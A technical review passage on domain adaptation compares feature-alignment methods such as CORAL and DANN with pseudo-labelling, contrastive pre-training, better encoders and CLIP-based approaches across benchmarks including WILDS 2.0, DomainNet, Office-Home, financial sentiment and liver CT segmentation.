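WILDS 2.0 is the broadest test on realistic data. Sagawa and colleagues created it by adding 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. They tested two alignment methods, CORAL and DANN, and three methods that train on pseudo-labels. They also pre-trained models on the unlabelled data, then trained them on the source labels as usual. To pre-train on images, they used SwAV, which sorts features into clusters and trains the encoder to put two altered copies of an image in the same cluster. For text, they used masked language modelling, in which the model predicts hidden words.

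For each method and dataset, they tried ten random settings and kept the one that did best on labelled data from a third set of domains, such as another hospital. They left SwAV and the masked language model at default settings during pre-training. Choosing settings this way is easier than in SKADA-Bench, which allows no labels from outside the source, but it still uses no labels from the target. Higher is better throughout the table, and the last column is for a model that also received the true labels of the "unlabelled" examples.

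| Task and measure | Source-only | CORAL | DANN | Best other method | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in slides, accuracy | 82.0% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 91.4% (SwAV) | – |
| Land use in satellite images, accuracy in worst region | 34.8% | 34.1% | 34.6% | 37.8% (Noisy Student) | 58.7% |
| Species in wildlife photographs, macro F1 | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 44.0 |
| Wealth from satellite images, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.45 (SwAV) | – |
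| Wheat heads in field photographs, detection accuracy | 50.5% | – | – | 49.3% (Noisy Student) | – |
| Activity of molecules, average precision | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | – |
| Toxic comments, accuracy in worst group | 66.6% | – | – | 66.9% (pseudo-labels) | 69.4% |
| Star ratings of reviews, accuracy for 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.9% (masked words) | 56.4% |

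(Macro F1 averages a score for each class that combines precision and recall, so rare species count as much as common ones.)

Neither CORAL nor DANN beat the source-only model on any of the six datasets where Sagawa and colleagues tested them. Some of the differences are small, and results on the tumour slides varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 7 points for both CORAL and the source-only model. CORAL's deficit of 4.1 points on the slides could be partly due to chance, but DANN's deficit of 13.6 points is less likely to be.

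The last column shows the accuracy gained by adding true labels for the extra data, which indicates how much adaptation could improve accuracy without them. On reviews, the labels added only 2.2 points, so no adaptation method could have gained much. On land use, they added 23.9 points, and the best method without them achieved 13% of that gain. The wildlife and comment datasets had no unlabelled target examples, so methods had to learn from other cameras and other comments. These two tests are therefore less informative about alignment with the target.

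For the tumour slides, data augmentation improved accuracy more than any alignment method did. The source-only model correctly classified 70.8% of patches from the new hospital without augmentation and 82.0% with it. The augmentation included random colour changes that imitate differences in staining, and it needed no data from the new hospital. SwAV used that hospital's unlabelled slides and added another 9.4 points. It took about three days on four graphics processors, whereas most of the other methods took less than a day on one.

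### Why the same methods helped on sketches

Sagawa and colleagues also checked that their code worked by running it on DomainNet, a standard research benchmark. The task was to classify sketches after training on labelled photographs. Most of the methods that had failed on the slides helped on this task.

| Method | Tumour slides, new hospital | Photographs to sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only, no augmentation | 70.8% | 34.9% |
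| Source-only | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| CORAL | 77.9% | 33.6% |
| DANN | 68.4% | 39.4% |
| Pseudo-labels | 67.7% | 36.1% |
| FixMatch | 71.0% | 50.2% |
| Noisy Student | 86.7% | 39.7% |
| SwAV | 91.4% | 38.2% |

A faulty implementation is unlikely to explain DANN's result on the slides, because the same implementation came within one percentage point of the 40.0% accuracy that another group had published for sketches. The slide and sketch tests differed in several ways, and no experiment has isolated the effect of each difference.

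One difference is that the researchers chose settings for the sketches using target labels, a common practice that favours methods with many settings. Another is that the encoder for sketches was pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the encoder for slides started from random weights. Pre-training seems to matter for adaptation. According to the summary in *PAS*, Tang and Jia (2023) found that without it, none of the methods they tested beat the source-only model when moving from synthetic to real images. But it can't be the whole explanation, since alignment didn't help with satellite or wildlife photographs, even though those encoders also started from ImageNet weights.

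The size and kind of the shift probably contributed too. The source-only model lost 46.6 points going from photographs to sketches, compared with 8.6 points between hospitals. A method that moves some examples to the wrong class can still raise accuracy overall when most predictions are already wrong, but it can do more harm when 82% are right. Augmentation had also corrected for part of the difference between hospitals before alignment started, while on sketches it added only one point. Differing class proportions, which force errors under full alignment, may have reduced accuracy further in the realistic datasets.

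The pseudo-label methods FixMatch and Noisy Student differ in when they label the unlabelled examples. FixMatch relabels the examples in every batch from the start of training. Noisy Student first trains a complete model, uses it to label all the examples, and then trains a new model on those labels. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that constant relabelling hurt FixMatch on the slides. It isn't always a disadvantage, though, since FixMatch beat Noisy Student by more than ten points on sketches.

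### Transfer without indistinguishable domains

SwAV did well on the slides although no term in its loss aligns the features of the two hospitals. Contrastive losses in general lack such a term. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Kendrick Shen and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation of why such pre-training can carry over to a new domain. As Jiao and colleagues summarise it, the argument concerns how strongly the random alterations connect one group of images to another.

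Take four groups: photographed dogs, photographed cats, sketched dogs and sketched cats. Two groups are strongly linked if altered copies of their images often look the same. A photographed dog, cropped and turned grey, may resemble a sketched dog. It may also resemble a photographed cat on the same sofa. It will rarely resemble a sketched cat, which differs in both class and style. Suppose the links have these strengths:

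- same class and same style: 10
- same class, different style: 3
- different class, same style: 2
- different class and different style: 1

In the version of contrastive learning that the theory covers, the encoder keeps the features that agree best with the links. A feature that gives each group a value of +1 or −1 scores the total strength of a group's links to groups with the same value, minus its links to groups with the opposite value. Besides a constant, there are three such features:

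- dogs against cats: 10 + 3 − 2 − 1 = 10
- photographs against sketches: 10 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 8
- photographed dogs and sketched cats against the rest: 10 + 1 − 3 − 2 = 6

If the encoder has room for only two of these features, it keeps the first two. A domain discriminator could then separate photographs from sketches perfectly using the second feature. But that feature has the same value for every photograph, so a head trained on photographs of both classes learns nothing from it and relies on the first, which separates dogs from cats equally well in sketches. A head that relied on the third feature would misclassify sketches, because that feature tracks the class in photographs and reverses it in sketches. The encoder leaves it out as long as the weakest link is between groups that differ in both class and domain.

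Making the domains indistinguishable is one way to carry a classifier over, but the two-class example also shows that it isn't necessary. If we add a second feature that is always 0 in the source and 10 in the target, and leave the first as it was, the proxy A-distance becomes 2, its maximum, but a head that uses only the first feature is still right 97.7% of the time. *PAS* relies on a similar assumption, that target examples lie closer to source examples of their own class than to those of other classes, even though each domain forms its own clusters.

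On this account, contrastive pre-training should help little when the alterations never make a sketched dog look like a photographed one. The photographed dog is then linked no more strongly to the sketched dog than to a sketched cat, so training doesn't favour the class feature over the misleading one. Random colour changes imitate a change of stain fairly well, but they don't turn a photograph into a drawing. SwAV's gains of 9.4 points on slides and 2.3 on sketches fit this explanation, although the difference in starting weights could also have produced them.

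### Better encoders leave less to recover

Kalluri and colleagues compared nine adaptation methods in a single framework with the same optimiser, starting weights and batch sizes. They kept each method's published settings and varied the encoder. All five encoders had between 22 and 30 million parameters and had been trained on the same ImageNet images.

In adaptation from photographs to clip art, the best method with ResNet-50, the usual encoder in this field, added about 9 percentage points to the source-only accuracy of 44.9%, a relative gain of 20%. With Swin, a transformer of similar size, the best method added about 4 points to a baseline of 55.5%, a relative gain of 7%. Switching from ResNet-50 to Swin without adaptation raised accuracy by 10.7 points, more than the best adaptation method added to ResNet-50. Combining Swin with adaptation still gave the highest accuracy, so better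 encoders reduce the benefit of adaptation without removing it. Between artworks and product pictures in Office-Home, the relative gain fell similarly, from 18% with ResNet-50 to 8% with Swin.

The ranking of methods also changed with the encoder. CDAN, from 2017, did best on clip art with three of the newer encoders. It beat PMTrans, a much more recent method designed for transformers, when both used the same encoder. Some of the apparent progress in adaptation methods probably came from better encoders.

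More unlabelled target data hardly helped. With a quarter of the target images, every method's accuracy on clip art was within one point of its accuracy with all of them. When adapting from paintings to photographs, accuracy levelled off at 10–15% of the target images. Using all the labelled source data instead of half raised target accuracy by up to 10 points. Kalluri and colleagues found that the accuracy of a domain discriminator also levelled off at about a quarter of the target data, which may be why adversarial methods stop improving there. In the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, more unlabelled data lowers the bound on target error, but only by shrinking its sampling term, and the joint error stays the same. The results therefore conflict with the theory less than Kalluri and colleagues believe.

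The choice of pre-training data mattered about as much as the encoder. Kalluri and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50 on one million labelled images from either ImageNet, a collection of places or a collection of wildlife, then adapted it to three tasks. In the next table, "matched" means pre-training on places for the place-recognition task and on wildlife for the bird-recognition task. ToAlign and MDD are alignment methods.

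| Pre-training | Method | US to Asian places | Bird photographs to drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Source-only | 34.6% | 50.2% |
| ImageNet | ToAlign | 30.4% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet | MDD | 30.8% | 59.8% |
| Matched | Source-only | 42.0% | 58.8% |
| Matched | ToAlign | 34.9% | 67.5% |
| Matched | MDD | 37.9% | 63.7% |

For birds, alignment and matched pre-training each improved accuracy substantially, and together they added 17.3 points. For places, matched pre-training added 7.4 points, but all four adaptation methods tested did worse than the source-only model, regardless of which images the encoder was pre-trained on. The bird task is similar to moving from photographs to sketches, because the same objects appear in a different style. Places in Asia and the United States look different for many reasons, and a kind of place may be common in one and rare in the other. The methods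 used their published settings, so better tuning might have reduced the loss in accuracy.

### Image-text models and the current leaders

The best results on the standard benchmarks now depend on CLIP and similar models, which learn from pairs of images and text and can classify images without training on the task (zero-shot classification). *COSMO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the following accuracies as of August 2026. COSMO and the other methods that don't use CLIP adapt a source-trained model without access to the source data.

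| Method | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 59.3% | 49.0% |
| SHOT | 71.9% | 82.7% |
| Best method without CLIP | 73.5% | 88.0% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| COSMO, same CLIP | 86.4% | 91.4% |
| COSMO, stronger CLIP | 88.4% | 92.0% |

On Office-Home, CLIP without source labels or adaptation was more accurate than every adapted model that didn't use it. The comparison is uneven because CLIP was trained on a vast number of internet images, including clip art and product pictures. But in practice, developers care about which model is more accurate, so a zero-shot model is now a baseline that any adaptation method should beat.

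COSMO combines the predictions of the source-trained model and CLIP rather than matching feature distributions. For each image, it gives more weight to the model whose prediction is more certain. Each weight is proportional to ln K − H, where K is the number of classes and H is the entropy of the prediction. Suppose there are two classes, and the source model gives "dog" a probability of 90% while CLIP gives it 30%. The weights are 0.82 and 0.18. COSMO raises each model's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them and rescales the result, which gives "dog" 84%. Both models then learn from these combined predictions, and the process repeats. Early in training, COSMO limits how far the combined predictions move from their starting values, especially for images on which they are already fairly certain. Only the adapted source model is used after training, so the gains don't require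 running CLIP on new images.

Adapting CLIP can also lower its accuracy. Chen and colleagues gave all the methods in their comparison the same CLIP image encoder and several labelled source domains. On DomainNet, zero-shot CLIP averaged 56.4% accuracy. Most methods improved on this, but AD-CLIP, which learns text prompts meant to suit every domain, fell to 52.4%. On infographics, accuracy dropped from 45.8% to 11.5%.

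The same comparison includes quick, crude drawings, a domain that CLIP's pre-training didn't cover well. Zero-shot accuracy on these drawings was 13.7%, and the best method using CLIP's text descriptions reached 20.1%. CSR, which uses the same image encoder but learns from the source labels and its own pseudo-labels instead of text, reached 38.0%. Source data is therefore still useful alongside large pre-trained models, at least for inputs unlike those the models were trained on.

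Some newer methods still align features, but they pull both source and target features towards those of a large frozen encoder rather than towards each other. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) does this for object detection in street scenes, using DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels. DINOv2 already gives similar features to the same kind of object in both domains, so the method doesn't have to match target objects to source objects, a step where ordinary alignment can pair the wrong classes. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) applies a related idea to labelling every pixel of a street scene, with video-game images as the source. It helped an older convolutional network more than a newer transformer, and its gains were smaller when it was added to better methods, much as in *UDA-Bench*.

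### Sentiment classifiers on frozen encoders

There is less evidence on current text encoders. In *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (July 2026), Tran, Lahni and colleagues trained classifiers on about 72,000 product and business reviews to tell positive from negative text. They kept each encoder frozen and trained a small network on its output, with or without alignment losses on that network's features. The target domains were film reviews and sentences from financial news.

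On film reviews, alignment made almost no difference. The four encoders had macro F1 scores between 0.856 and 0.928 without it, and no combination of losses improved any of them by more than 0.003. The next table gives the results on financial news. Three of the encoders are general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. FinBERT is much smaller but was trained on financial text. The contrastive loss uses only source labels and pulls together the features of texts with the same sentiment, without comparing the domains.

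| Added loss | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | FinBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| All three | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

Alignment roughly doubled the score of the smallest general encoder, but DANN lowered FinBERT's by 0.106. Tran and colleagues suggest that alignment helps encoders that hold little information about the target domain and hurts those that already hold a lot. The small network has to discard whatever is peculiar to financial text to make financial text and product reviews indistinguishable, and that information may be what makes FinBERT good at the task. MMD, which also aligns the domains, didn't hurt FinBERT, so the problem may be specific to adversarial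 training or to the fixed weight given to each loss.

These results come from a test set of 93 financial sentences. A drop of 0.106 in accuracy corresponds to roughly ten sentences, and an improvement of 0.021 to about two. Except for the 8B encoder's, the figures come from single training runs. The alignment losses used the same 93 sentences as the test.

The smallest encoder's baseline macro F1 of 0.309 is close to the 0.28 or so that a classifier would get on this test by calling every sentence negative, so its head probably put almost everything in one class. A different boundary might well have separated the sentences. The 8B encoder's results support this reading. It scored 0.421 when the network trained for financial news from the start, but 0.944 when the network first adapted to film reviews and then to financial news, with all three losses. For this encoder, the order of training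 made a far larger difference than any choice of alignment loss.

### Labelling part of the target

Another alternative to alignment is to pay for some target labels. *DAM* (2025) presents a method that chooses which target examples to label and combines them with guidance from an image-text model. Its motivation is that a few labels can substantially improve on adaptation without labels. The full-label results in WILDS 2.0 indicate that the value of paying for labels depends on the dataset. Labels for the extra target data raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 58.7% for satellite images, but labels for about 1.5 million more comments added less than 3 points in toxicity classification.

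Those results come from labelling everything, so they are little guide to the effect of a hundred labels. A developer who is unsure whether to collect more can label a sample in stages and check whether accuracy on a held-out part of it is still rising. Augmentation has a different limitation, which is that it requires knowing which changes to an input preserve its label. Such changes are well established for photographs but not for text or molecules, so Sagawa and colleagues left augmentation out for those datasets. It also had no effect on estimates of wealth from satellite images, which have seven colour channels instead of three.

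### Where alignment still gives clear gains

The best recent case comes from medical imaging, where Miralles and colleagues adapted a network that outlines the liver from ordinary CT to cone-beam CT. Their best run closed 94% of the gap to a network trained on labeled cone-beam scans. Most of this gain held over a wide range of settings, but the public dataset has only 39 cone-beam scans, about 13 of which were used for testing. The method also beat the other adaptation methods on a private collection of 573 scans.

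Larger pre-trained models didn't solve this problem by themselves. VISTA-3D, a general model for segmenting CT scans, scored 42.7% on the public cone-beam scans when run automatically and 80.0% when given ten points known to lie inside the liver. Miralles and colleagues improved it further by aligning its features. Training on pseudo-labels did no better than the source-only network, probably because the first labels were too poor. The conditions suited alignment unusually well because the organ and the meaning of the label were the same in both domains, every patient has a liver, and the domains differed mainly in how the machines form an image.

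Pathology poses a similar problem, since the same tissue looks different under different stains and scanners, but the evidence there is less complete. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) trained a small network with gradient reversal on top of frozen pathology encoders. The network suppressed the features that identify the hospital and largely preserved those that identify the disease. This is encouraging, given how easily the hospital can be identified from such encoders' features, but suppressing that information doesn't necessarily improve accuracy at a new hospital.

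Changes of artistic style are the other setting with consistent gains. On drawings of birds, alignment added 12.6 points with ordinary pre-training and still added 8.7 when the encoder had already learned from wildlife photographs. DANN raised accuracy on sketches by a more modest 3.5 points and lowered it on photographs by 4.7, which matters if the same classifier has to handle both.
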